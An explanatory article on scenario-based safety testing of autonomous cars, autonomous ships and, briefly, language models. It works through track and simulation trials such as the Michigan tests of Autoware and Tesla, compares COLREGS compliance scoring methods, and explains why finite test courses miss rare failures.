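# Scenario-based testing of learned systems before release, and why it misses rare failures

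## What a test before release is asked to show

In scenario-based testing, testers stage situations like those an automated system will meet in use and score how it responds before it is released. Regulators and developers use the method for self-driving cars and autonomous ships, and AI companies do something similar when they put a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) through prepared conversations and tasks. The method descends from the driving test and the vehicle inspection. It is good at showing whether a system can handle a particular situation, but it usually misses failures that occur once in many thousands or millions of uses, and wide use will eventually produce them.

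*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial that illustrates what passing a test can involve. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test track, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software went through ten staged encounters. In five of them, a low robotic platform carrying a dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path. In the other five, a platform carrying a dummy child crossed the road where there was no crosswalk. The encounters ranged from low to high risk. The Tesla approached at about 20 miles per hour and avoided a collision every time.

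So this car, with this software, could handle a turning car and a crossing child in ten particular arrangements of distance and speed. It is hard to conclude much more, because a car that crashed in one of every twenty such encounters would still get through ten without a crash about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues presented the trial as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car on a track without access to its software, not as a full test of the Tesla.

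### Terms

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, so written rules don't fully describe it. A scenario is a described situation, with a start, other actors and events, in which the system under test has to act, such as an oncoming car turning left across the lane. A test case is a scenario with every parameter fixed, including the starting gap and the other car's speed. A run is one execution of a test case, and runs of the same case can have different results. A test course is a fixed set of scenarios, on a track, on water or in simulation, that a system must complete to pass. The Tesla trial had two scenarios and ten test cases.

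Papers use the terms "test case" and "scenario" slightly differently. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) counts the pass/fail criteria as part of the test case. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reserves "scenario" for the sequence of states that results from running a test case.

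A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds, users and tasks for which its makers intend to release it. The car industry calls these the operational design domain. Exposure is how much people use the system, and the failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure under real conditions of use. The share of cases a system fails on a course is not its failure rate, because the course's designer chose what proportion of the encounters would be dangerous.

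The sensible unit of exposure depends on the system. For a self-driving car it is usually the mile, and the failure testers care about most is a collision. A ship may go for hours without meeting another vessel, so hours or encounters work better than distance. An autonomous ship must also follow the COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, which leave much to a mariner's judgement. For a language model, testers measure exposure in requests, and a popular model can receive a billion of them within days. These requests are in ordinary language and can be about almost any subject. The model's failures include harmful answers and, where it can operate software, harmful actions.

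### Three claims a test may support

A developer who reports a passed test may be claiming that the system can do a task, that it follows the rules, or that it fails less often than a stated rate, and each claim needs different evidence.

To show that a system can do a task, the tester needs cases that require the system to do it. Li and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a main road while another car approaches at the same speed. If a collision requires both cars to be within 5 metres of the merge point at once, a car that ignores the other will still pass, by luck, every case in which their distances to that point differ by more than 10 metres. Li and colleagues want test cases in which the car fails unless it changes its speed. They also want the cases to be possible to pass, because an unavoidable crash is not evidence of incompetence.

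A course with suitable cases tests this claim well. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity on 14 basic competencies, such as following a car or turning right. Each competency had between 33 and 99 test cases, each run three times, and one collision in any run meant failure. Autoware passed 6 of the 14.

To show that a system follows a rule, a test needs a version of the rule precise enough to check against a recording, and cases in which the rule applies. A course can supply those cases, since its designer can make sure that a red light or a crossing vessel appears. But a system can obey the rules and still crash. In the Michigan simulations, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout, did not yield to drivers who forced their way in, and repeatedly hit them. The evidence is also limited to the rules that the course tests. Autoware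 made the correct decision at the traffic light in all 40 cases, but Liu and colleagues designed a specific check for no other traffic law.

A claim about the failure rate is harder to support. Situations must come up in the test as often as they will after release, or the tester must know how far the proportions differ and correct for it. The test must also include enough exposure for failures to appear. On the course, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs where someone crossed without a crosswalk, and never hit a car that cut in front of it. To convert those two figures into crashes per mile, the tester would need to know how often, per mile, pedestrians cross this way and cars cut in.

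For that reason Liu and colleagues ran a second test, in which Autoware drove about 3,500 laps through simulated traffic. They had tuned the traffic until its simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan, roughly 3 times per million miles. They made dangerous moments more frequent than in real traffic, then corrected for this when estimating the crash rate. Autoware's rate was about 3 crashes per thousand miles, a thousand times the human figure. The estimate still omits crashes caused by failing to detect an object, because the researchers gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects.

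Much public discussion is about the failure rate, regardless of what the test measured. For instance, a draft UN regulation on automated driving would require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's (UN News, 2026), which is most naturally read as a comparison of how often each crashes. Singapore separates the kinds of evidence to some extent. According to the Land Transport Authority's guide *Autonomous Vehicles*, a vehicle must first pass a closed-circuit test of basic manoeuvres. Before it may run driverless, it must also be assessed on its actual route, with an operator on board to intervene. In a written parliamentary reply, *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026), the acting transport minister said that this assessment includes covering "sufficient distance" on the route without intervention, but he gave no figure.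 Driving the real route makes the sample representative, but the distance driven determines how low a failure rate the assessment can support.

### Why the driving licence is a poor model

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) compares its test centre to a driving school in *Fact or Fiction* (2026). The situations on its circuit are much like those a human learner faces. Loi (2025) reports in *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* that a car there meets a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, a jaywalking dummy and another dummy standing in the road.

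A human driving test measures very little by itself. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) note that examiners do not test whether a candidate can handle novel situations or use common sense. Licensing deals with those abilities indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and a short drive with an official. Society accepts this because it has long experience of how people develop and what they can do. A candidate already knows, for example, that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road. The crash rate of human drivers comes from accident records over enormous distances, not from driving tests. Koopman and Wagner argue that no equivalent test of mature judgement exists for self-driving cars.

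Nevada tried a test of this kind in May 2012, when state officials rode through Las Vegas in Google's self-driving Toyota Prius, and the car passed. Records that Harris later obtained for *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* show that Google chose the route and set limits on road and weather conditions, that its engineers took control twice, and that the drive included no roundabouts. These are fair criticisms, but a stricter test of the same length, 22 kilometres (about 14 miles), would also have given little evidence about crash rates. At the crash rate later estimated for Autoware, a thousand times worse than that of human drivers, a car would finish that distance without a crash about 96 times in 100.

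If brakes stop a car safely from 60 miles per hour, a vehicle inspector can assume that they will also do so from 50. Neurohr and colleagues describe a similar assumption in scenario-based testing, that slight changes to a scenario produce slight changes in the outcome. They warn that this is doubtful wherever machine learning processes the sensor data, because small changes of input can make a trained classifier give the wrong answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, rely on the assumption to justify a certificate of competency from a finite set of passed cases. They assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their worked example, a car cutting in, they set the probability of a hidden failure around a passed case to zero.

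Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots in simulation to see whether any would pass a test and then fail an easier version with more room around the car. The tests covered merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. All four end-to-end autopilots, in which a trained model handles most of the path from sensors to driving, failed this way in one or two of the four settings, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases there. Of the four built from separate modules, only one did, during lane changes. These are research and open-source systems, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial cars. Still, a tester who ran only the hardest cases and assumed the autopilot would pass the rest would have missed these failures. Autoware had a similar fault in the Michigan traffic simulation. It got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when another car entered at one particular relative position.

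The result can also change when the same case is repeated. Liu and colleagues ran Autoware three times on each of 91 test cases, all simulated left turns across oncoming traffic. They reported a collision rate of 2.56%, which works out to 7 collisions in 273 runs. Since 7 is not a multiple of 3, at least one case must have ended in a collision on some runs but not others. Some of that variation may come from the simulator rather than the driving software, but a tester who ran each case once could not have noticed it.

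A person who passes a driving test is much the same driver a week later, but a developer can replace a learned system's software overnight, and retraining to fix one fault may alter behaviour elsewhere. Strictly, the ten passes at Mcity are evidence only about version 12.5.5. Koopman and Wagner doubt that any company could afford to collect full-scale road evidence again before each periodic update, so in practice developers reuse some of the old evidence and have to argue that it still applies to the new version.

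### Rare failures

A rare failure is one that happens so seldom that a test will probably miss it, though wide use will reveal it. Whether a failure counts as rare therefore depends on the size of the test. A fault that is rare for a ten-case trial may be obvious after a million runs.

Suppose a language model does something harmful in one request out of a million, and its developer tests it on 1,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that the failure appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1%. If the model handles a billion requests after release, the developer should expect about 1,000 failures. A model without the fault would always pass the test, and this one would pass 99.9% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. If someone writes the 1,000 scenarios instead, the chance of seeing the failure could be higher, because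 the writer has guessed what might cause it. The chance could also be zero, if the failure depends on a condition that none of the scenarios contains, and then repeating them will not help.

Rare failures also add up. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data, 10 billion miles of simulation built on that data, and 10 million miles of road testing to check the simulation. If the car has 100 separate weaknesses, each causing a fatal crash once in 100 million miles on average, together they cause one every million miles. The situations that trigger about 37 of these weaknesses would never occur in the recorded data, and a simulation built from it may well lack them too. If the developer fixed all the other weaknesses, the car would still have a fatal crash about every 2.7 million miles, even though each weakness on its own seemed to meet a target of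 one per 100 million miles.

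## Building the test course

A test reveals a failure only if one of its scenarios contains the conditions that trigger that failure, so the designer's choices limit what a pass can mean. Designers usually begin with the operating conditions and list the competencies a vehicle needs in them. They write a scenario for each competency, decide which of its features will vary, and use recorded traffic to find realistic ranges for those features. Then they discard the combinations that are too easy to be informative and those in which nobody could avoid a crash, and choose test cases from what remains.

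The Behavioral Competency Test, which Liu and colleagues designed at the University of Michigan, follows this order. Its operating conditions were American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather, which excludes rain and darkness. The team picked 14 competencies for these conditions from a larger library, partly using local crash statistics. The 14 cover every type of multi-vehicle collision in those statistics (head-on, angle, rear-end and sideswipe) and pedestrian collisions.

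Liu and colleagues report that these types made up 63.3% of all crashes in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. That figure counts types of crash, so a left-turn scenario with two cars on a clear day is counted as covering every left-turn crash in the county, including those at night or in snow. The figure is also based on crashes by human drivers, and a learned system may crash in other ways.

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

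Car engineers describe the same scenario at three levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines these as functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car follows a truck around a bend in the right-hand lane of a motorway". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. The bend becomes a radius, the lanes get a width, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. The designer can also attach probabilities to the ranges or make one parameter depend on another, such as lane width on the radius of the bend.

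A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter. The tester turns it into a test case by adding the expected behaviour and the equipment for running it. ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) similarly defines a test case as inputs, steps, a test platform and pass/fail criteria that serve a particular objective.

The levels exist because safety experts describe hazards in sentences, while a simulator requires numbers, and a lot of detail can be lost in converting one to the other. Menzel and colleagues kept their truck example short, but noted that an engineer could also specify the truck's dimensions, weight and engine power. If nobody does, every truck in the test may weigh the same, and a failure that occurs only with a heavy truck can't appear, however many bends the tester tries.

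Recordings can fill some of these gaps. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes a procedure in which engineers pick concrete scenarios from a recorded motorway drive and match each one to a logical scenario, creating a new one if none fits. Regulations are another source. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that derived logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system from a UN regulation. Neither source helps much with situations that are missing from the recordings and that no regulator thought of.

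### A worked example: the cut-in

In the cut-in scenario, a car in the next lane moves over in front of the automated car. Real cut-ins differ in many ways, but Liu and colleagues varied only the gap between the cars and their relative speed, both taken when the other car starts to move sideways. From then on, the other car holds a constant speed, follows a fixed curve into the lane and does not react to the automated car. Those two numbers determine the whole case, so a track team can reproduce it easily, but the test never includes a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

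To find realistic values, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic, and fitted a distribution to the gaps and relative speeds. They then graded every combination by how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid a collision, because random draws from the distribution would be mostly easy cases.

If the automated car is closing on the other at *v* metres per second across a gap of *d* metres, the simplest estimate of the braking needed is *v*²/(2*d*). This estimate ignores reaction time and the time the other car takes to change lanes. The table applies it to a closing speed of 4 metres per second (about 9 mph) and uses Liu and colleagues' boundaries between risk levels.

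| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Gap when closing at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 0.27 | over 30 m |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | 4.1 to 30 m |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | 1.8 to 4.1 m |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | 1.1 to 1.8 m |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 | under 1.1 m |

The first three boundaries are based on how hard drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins. About 80% braked harder than 0.27 m/s², 10% harder than 1.96 m/s² and 1% harder than 4.41 m/s². The last boundary is roughly the hardest braking possible on a dry road. Because only about 1% of drivers braked as hard as the high-risk cases require, even this set of 11,701 cut-ins contains just 117 or so examples.

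Liu and colleagues discarded the trivial and infeasible combinations and drew 36 test cases from the rest, sampling the high-risk region most densely. They used a formula meant to give 95% confidence that no failure lies between the tested points.

Leaving out unavoidable crashes is reasonable in a test of reactions. But a crash may have become unavoidable because of the car's own earlier driving, such as lingering in someone's blind spot, and a test that starts when the other car moves can't detect that. I would worry more about leaving out the trivial cases.

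Autoware hit left-turning cars in 39 of 96 low-risk runs, so a low risk grade doesn't guarantee a pass. Some of the discarded cases might also have ended in collisions.

### Autoware's results

The full test had 783 simulated cases, each run three times. One collision in any run was enough to fail the competency being tested. Autoware passed the six competencies at the bottom of the table.

| Situation | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision |
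|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.24% |
| Other car turning left across the path | 99 | 55.56% |
| Other car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.95% |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32.43% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 6.67% |
| Other car turning right into the path | 72 | 2.78% |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.56% |
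| Car cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Following a car | 40 | 0% |
| Car in the next lane drifting over | 36 | 0% |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Stopped car partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0% |

The collisions in unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow) came from five of the 91 cases, and none of the five ended in a collision in all three runs. A tester who ran each case once would have seen a collision in two or three of the five on average.

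This inconsistency also appeared in the runs in which another car turned right into Autoware's path. In one case, the cars were 1.25 seconds from colliding when the first run began, and Autoware crashed without braking. In the other two runs of that case, the cars began 1.26 to 1.28 seconds from colliding, and Autoware braked and avoided a crash. These differences of a few hundredths of a second occurred in a simulator, and real machinery on a track would probably produce larger ones.

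Some of the runs without a collision are poor evidence of skill. When a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, 21 of the 99 runs ended safely, but the car gave way in only 6 of them. In the other 15, it got past before the pedestrian reached its path. When an oncoming car drifted into the lane, Autoware did not steer away in any of the 153 runs, yet 44 ended safely. In 20 of those, the two cars squeezed past each other. The other 24 ended with the cars still 10 to 25 metres apart, because the other car had hardly left its own lane. If the course had included only those 44 cases, Autoware would have passed a competency that it showed no sign of having.

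The cut-in result also looks weaker than it first appears. Autoware avoided a collision in all 108 runs, but its average braking was close to 2 m/s² every time, regardless of how much braking the situation required. That was usually enough, because the runs required less braking than their risk labels implied. At least 43 of them came from high-risk cases, which should have required more than 4.41 m/s², yet only one run did. One possible reason is that the labels are based on the car travelling at its normal speed of 8.3 m/s, and Autoware may already have slowed down for the car beside it. ISO's procedure should catch this, since it includes checking after each run whether the test case that took place matched the one specified.

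The pass criterion is also narrow, since any run without contact counts as a success. When a stopped car partly blocked the lane, Autoware drove past without stopping in a third of the runs, leaving a gap as small as about 25 centimetres.

In these runs too, the researchers bypassed perception, the part of the software that uses sensor data to work out what is nearby, and supplied the true positions of other road users. Failure to detect the pedestrian therefore can't explain the 78.79%, and on a real road any detection errors would be an additional source of failure.

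### Simulation, closed track and open road

A tester can run thousands of cases cheaply and safely in simulation and repeat them almost exactly, but the sensors, physics and road users are only models. On a closed track, the vehicle, sensors and road surface are real, and the tester can repeat a case fairly closely. However, each run takes staff, equipment and track time, and a collision can do real damage.

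Only an open road has real traffic in its real proportions. But testers can't arrange or repeat a particular cut-in, and a mistake can injure a member of the public. Most miles are also uneventful, so testers must drive a long way for each informative encounter.

Regulators increasingly want manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed UN regulation that requires all three. AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the UN's forum on vehicle rules has adopted a framework that names the same methods. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, describes an earlier UN plan that also included audits.

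Testers can use dummies to stage dangerous encounters on a track. In the Tesla trial at Mcity, the platforms under the dummies were low enough for the Tesla to drive over without damaging them. A precise satellite positioning unit on the Tesla let each platform adjust its movement until distance and speed matched the test case. The test equipment sent nothing to the Tesla, which had to detect the dummies with its own sensors. Liu and colleagues first measured the Tesla's speed on the empty road, then used it to calculate the ten cases.

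The Tesla's ten passes are weak evidence about rare failures, but they rule out a very bad system. If the Tesla had been as likely to collide as Autoware was in the same two scenarios, the chance of ten passes would have been less than one in 100,000, assuming the cases were equally hard.

Robotic dummies are practical for simulating one or two road users but not a whole street. For heavier traffic, Mcity uses augmented reality. A real car drives on the empty track while a computer simulates other vehicles around it. The car and the simulation exchange information so that the real and virtual vehicles can respond to each other. Testers can draw the virtual vehicles into the car's camera images or send their positions directly to the driving software.

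Liu and colleagues chose the second option when they demonstrated their separate traffic-based test on a track, using a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware. In one encounter a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it, harming no one. A trial like this includes the car's real brakes, steering and tyres, but leaves out detection unless the testers use the camera images.

The gap between simulation and reality can bias a result in either direction. Bypassing the car's perception system makes the car look safer than it is. Suppose a car's cameras miss one pedestrian in 500. A simulator that gives the car every pedestrian's true position will never show the resulting collisions, no matter how many cases it runs.

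Unrealistic road users can make a car look worse than it is. In two low-risk roundabout cases, the Autoware car began to brake about 3 metres before the point where the cars' paths met and slowed almost to a stop just beyond it. The other car, moving at little more than walking pace, hit the Autoware car from behind in all six runs. A human driving the other car at that speed might well have stopped.

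ISO's procedure therefore includes checking whether the simulation was valid. A team can repeat some of the simulated cases on a track and compare the recordings, but this works best for common outcomes. If a collision occurs once in 10,000 simulated runs, a team that can do only 50 runs on the track has almost no chance of telling whether the real rate is the same, ten times higher or zero.

### Staging encounters at sea

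Ship testers face similar choices. Mediavilla Varas, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2017) tested a collision-avoidance system on desktop computers and networked bridge simulators, and were also putting it on an unmanned vessel. In *Methods for Testing COLREGS Compliance in Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Molina (2024) based her test cases on past collisions, navigational incidents and expert knowledge, and kept the real-world staging simple.

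The COLREGS sort encounters between two powered vessels into three main types. In a head-on meeting, both turn to starboard (right). In a crossing, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other should "stand on" (keep its course and speed). In overtaking, the vessel coming up from behind keeps clear.

*An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* (Heistand and Payne, 2025) describes sea trials that include all three types. The vessel under test takes both the give-way and the stand-on role, and the other vessel sometimes obeys the rules and sometimes breaks them. The testers choose starting bearings, headings and speeds that would bring the vessels closer than a set minimum distance if neither acted. They also start the vessels far enough apart that the one under test has a steady track of the other before it needs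 to manoeuvre.

Heistand and Payne wanted to compare successive versions of the same software, so they chose days with calm seas and light winds and kept other traffic out of the area. These conditions are sensible for a comparison but much easier than many of those in which a ship will work, so good results there are weak evidence of how the software would perform in rough water or a busy strait.

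A harder test uses another vessel that breaks the rules by failing to give way. The rules require the ship under test to hold its course and speed at first. It may manoeuvre once it becomes clear that the other vessel is not taking proper action, and it must act if the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. Testing this whole sequence would require the other vessel's crew to hold a collision course until very late. Heistand and Payne leave the final emergency stage for separate evaluation, so their trials do not cover the stage when a mistake would matter most.

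The starting geometry can change which rule applies. *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Frey, Kargén and Varró, 2025) classifies encounters by bearing, measured clockwise from the ship's bow. A vessel within 5° of the bow on either side is head-on. From 5° to 112.5° it is crossing from starboard, and from 247.5° to 355° it is crossing from port. The remaining sector, behind the ship, counts as overtaking.

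At a range of two nautical miles, moving the other vessel about 130 metres sideways changes its bearing from 4° to 6°. Under these limits, that changes a head-on meeting, in which both vessels should turn, into a crossing in which only the ship under test should turn. The same shift on the port side would require the ship to hold its course. The 112.5° limit comes from the COLREGS, but they describe head-on meetings only in terms of "nearly reciprocal" courses, so the 5° limit is a matter of interpretation. A tester who applies it strictly could fault a ship whose designers reasonably chose 8°.

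A small error in speed can remove the collision risk that a test is meant to create. Two vessels approaching the same point at right angles, each three nautical miles away and travelling at 10 knots, will collide after 18 minutes. If a current slows one of them to 9 knots, they will pass about 410 metres apart. A ship with its minimum passing distance set to 370 metres would then have no need to manoeuvre, and a tester who looked only at the outcome might record a successful avoidance.

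Heistand and Payne warn that small variations in the set-up can have large effects. They include borderline encounters in their trials, such as those between crossing and head-on, but recommend exploring these boundaries in simulation, where the tester can control the variables.

Encounters between several vessels are even harder to stage. Frey and colleagues automated the car industry's three levels to create them. Their program generates functional scenarios, converts them into geometric constraints and searches for exact starting positions. It finds varied, high-risk arrangements of up to six vessels within a few minutes. In some multi-vessel encounters, a ship must give way to one vessel but hold its course and speed for another, a conflict that cannot arise in Heistand and Payne's two-vessel trials.

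## Scoring compliance with rules

After a staged encounter, the tester has a recording of each ship's path and must decide whether the ship under test obeyed the COLREGS. The rules give few numbers. They require action "in ample time", a "safe distance" and changes of course that are "readily apparent". A program that scores thousands of simulated encounters can't rely on a mariner's sense of what those phrases mean, so whoever writes it has to define them numerically.

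Some of these numbers have a legal basis. *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) reports that case law puts the smallest readily apparent turn at 35°, while common practice is at least 30°. When ships meeting head-on have collided, courts have held those that turned too little partly to blame. Other numbers are closer to rules of thumb. Heistand and Payne treat 5 knots as a clear change of speed, because a smaller change would hardly alter the bow wave and wake that another crew can see.

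Woerner and colleagues found many papers that claimed COLREGS compliance without saying how much of the rules they meant or how they had measured it. One algorithm correctly never turned left in a head-on meeting, but it did not seem to prefer right turns large enough for the other ship to notice.

### The MIT road test

Woerner and colleagues at MIT wanted a "road test" for autonomous ships to pass before they sail among crewed vessels. Their program takes the recorded tracks, which it treats as accurate, and works out which rule applied. It then calculates a safety score and a separate score for each rule, all from 0 to 100%.

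The program chooses the rule from two angles at the moment of detection: the bearing of the other ship from the bow of the ship under test, and the bearing of the ship under test from the other ship's bow. By default, it treats the meeting as head-on if each ship is within 13° of the other's bow.

Frey and colleagues set their limit at 5°. If two ships are on a collision course at equal speeds and the ship under test has the other 10° to port, it must turn to starboard under the MIT default but hold its course under the 5° limit.

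The safety score depends on the closest point of approach, the moment when the ships are nearest. The evaluator picks four distances and gives each a score, and the simplest version of the method connects these points with straight lines. The values in this table are invented.

| Distance at the closest point | Meaning | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nautical miles or less | Collision | 0% |
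| 0.2 nautical miles | Near miss | 20% |
| 0.5 nautical miles | Minimum acceptable | 60% |
| 1 nautical mile or more | Preferred | 100% |

A ship that passes at 0.35 nautical miles is halfway between the near-miss distance and the minimum distance, so it scores 40%. If another evaluator kept the same percentages but set the minimum at 0.3 nautical miles and the preferred distance at 0.6, the same pass would score 67%.

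Distance alone also doesn't distinguish a ship that has just crossed another's bow from one that has passed safely behind its stern. Woerner and colleagues therefore allow for pose, the angles between the two ships at their closest point. In their example, the pose factor is zero if the other ship is pointing straight at the ship under test, and it rises to 1 at an angle of 80°. For a smaller angle *α* it is (1 − cos *α*)/(1 − cos 80°), which gives 0.28 at 40°. A matching factor for the view from the ship under test is 1 if the other ship is well behind its beam.

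The evaluator must then decide how to combine pose with distance. Multiplying them lowers the 40% to 11%, while treating pose as a bonus of up to 20% raises the 40% to 42%. Woerner and colleagues offer both methods and several others.

Each rule score starts at 100%, and faults reduce it. A give-way ship loses marks for acting late, in proportion to how much of the detection distance has gone before it manoeuvres. If it detects the other ship at 4 nautical miles and turns at 2, it receives half the maximum deduction. It also loses marks for a manoeuvre that is hard to see and, in a crossing, for passing ahead of the other ship. A stand-on ship loses up to 50 percentage points for changing course, with no deduction below 2° and the full deduction from 30°.

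Some of the default settings interact in odd ways. For a give-way ship, the published procedure ignores any visibility deduction smaller than 30%. Since the deduction falls steadily from 50% for no turn to zero for a 30° turn, a ship that turns 13° loses nothing, although courts expect more than twice that. In head-on meetings the procedure has no such allowance, and a ship making the same turn would lose 28%. Evaluators can change all these settings, so two laboratories that both say they use the method may be applying quite different standards.

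A recording also doesn't show why a ship manoeuvred. Courts allow a stand-on ship to slow down to pick up a pilot, for instance, and Woerner and colleagues say that a scorer should not penalise this. To apply that exception, the program would have to determine what the ship would have done without the other vessel there, a problem they leave largely to future work.

Tengesdal and Johansen, in *Simulation Framework and Software Environment for Evaluating Automatic Ship Collision Avoidance Algorithms*, mention several testing tools that use or extend this method. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) presents a comparable scoring method and acknowledges that its weights and parameters reflect its authors' interpretation of the rules.

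### The Johns Hopkins score

Heistand and Payne, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, based their score on the rubrics that teachers use to grade essays. The overall score is a weighted average of ten marks, each from 0 to 1.

| What the mark measures | Full marks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First change of course | 30° or more | 1 |
| First change of speed | 5 knots or more | 1 |
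| Number of course changes | None (zero marks for ten) | 1 |
| Number of speed changes | None (zero marks for ten) | 1 |
| Time spent wavering between courses | None | 1 |
| Time spent wavering between speeds | None | 1 |
| Distance travelled | The straight-line distance | 1 |
| Time taken | The straight-line time | 1 |
| Closest distance to the other ship | The required minimum | 3 |
| Distance when crossing the other ship's bow | What the other ship covers in six minutes | 2 |

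The weights add up to 13. Suppose a ship passes at only 30% of the required distance and gets full marks for everything else. It earns 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for distance and 10 for the rest, so its score is 10.9/13 = 0.84. A second ship keeps the full distance by making a proper turn, and doesn't change speed because it doesn't need to. It loses 1 point for not changing speed, so with full marks for everything else it scores 12/13 = 0.92. The first ship came dangerously close and the second did nothing wrong, but their scores differ by only 0.08.

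Heistand and Payne's examples don't quite match their formula. In one, a ship makes a single clear turn at constant speed, passes 1.97 nautical miles from the other ship when the required distance is 2, and scores 0.99. The printed formula allows at most 0.92 for a ship that keeps its speed, so their software presumably treats an unchanged speed differently. In the other example, a ship changes course and speed several times before passing at 1.89 nautical miles and scores 0.74, lower than the 0.84 for a ship that passes at 0.6 nautical miles without repeated changes.

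The whole score becomes zero if the mark for time, closest distance or bow crossing is zero, a rule meant to prevent the worst results of averaging. But the mark for closest distance is the actual distance divided by the required distance, so it reaches zero only when the actual distance does. A ship that passes 37 metres from another, 1% of a required 2 nautical miles, can still score 0.77. If the scorer measures distance between the ships' positioning antennas without allowing for their hulls, two large ships could collide at that distance without the score becoming zero.

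The automatic zero also doesn't cover turns in the wrong direction. The formula uses the size of the turn but not its direction, so a ship that turns 30° to port in a head-on meeting gets full marks for its change of course. The printed formula has no separate version for stand-on ships, so one that correctly holds its course and speed would get nothing for the first two marks and could score at most 11/13 = 0.85.

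These faults matter less for comparing versions of the same software, as Heistand and Payne did. A developer who sees the score fall can check the ten marks to see what changed. The faults would matter a great deal if a regulator used the overall score to decide whether a ship was safe.

Averaging over many encounters can hide a rare failure, just as averaging over marks hides a close pass. If a ship scores 0.95 in 999 encounters and zero in one because of a collision, its average is 0.949. Reports of the average should therefore also include the lowest score and the number of zeros.

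### Hard limits and margins

Another approach is to write each rule as a condition that the ship either meets or breaks. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) does this in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what must hold until something else happens. Researchers have also written road traffic rules for self-driving cars in this notation.

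Krasowski and Althoff's rule for crossings applies when a ship must give way and the situation lasts through a reaction time of 60 seconds. The ship then has to make its avoiding manoeuvre, including a turn of at least 20°, within 130 seconds, and the two ships must be off their collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds. A ship that turns 25° meets the turn requirement but gets only 0.83 for its change of course under the Johns Hopkins formula.

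When a rule is a hard limit, good scores on other measures can't make up for breaking it. But a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a ship that breaks the limit by a metre from one that breaks it by a mile. Temporal logic can supply a margin, usually called robustness, which measures how far the ship was from breaking the rule or how badly it broke it.

*Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) uses margins from −1 to 1. The margin is positive if the ship kept the rule and negative if it broke it. When a rule has several requirements, its margin is the lowest of their margins, so a high margin on one requirement can't make up for a low margin on another.

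The next table compares the Johns Hopkins average with a simple distance margin, which is the actual distance divided by the required 2 nautical miles, minus 1. The two middle rows are Heistand and Payne's examples with the scores they reported.

| Behaviour | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Average score | Distance margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes close, otherwise perfect | 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.70 |
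| Changes course and speed repeatedly | 1.89 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Makes one clear turn | 1.97 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Makes one clear turn and keeps full distance | 2 | 0.92 | 0 |

Under a strict limit of 2 nautical miles, the first three ships would fail, including one whose handling Heistand and Payne thought nearly perfect. The margins at least show that the first ship's violation was far worse than the others. They also give some warning of rare failures. If a ship passes 1,000 tests with margins mostly close to zero, small changes in wind or timing could easily push it into violations, but a count of passes would not distinguish it from a ship with large margins.

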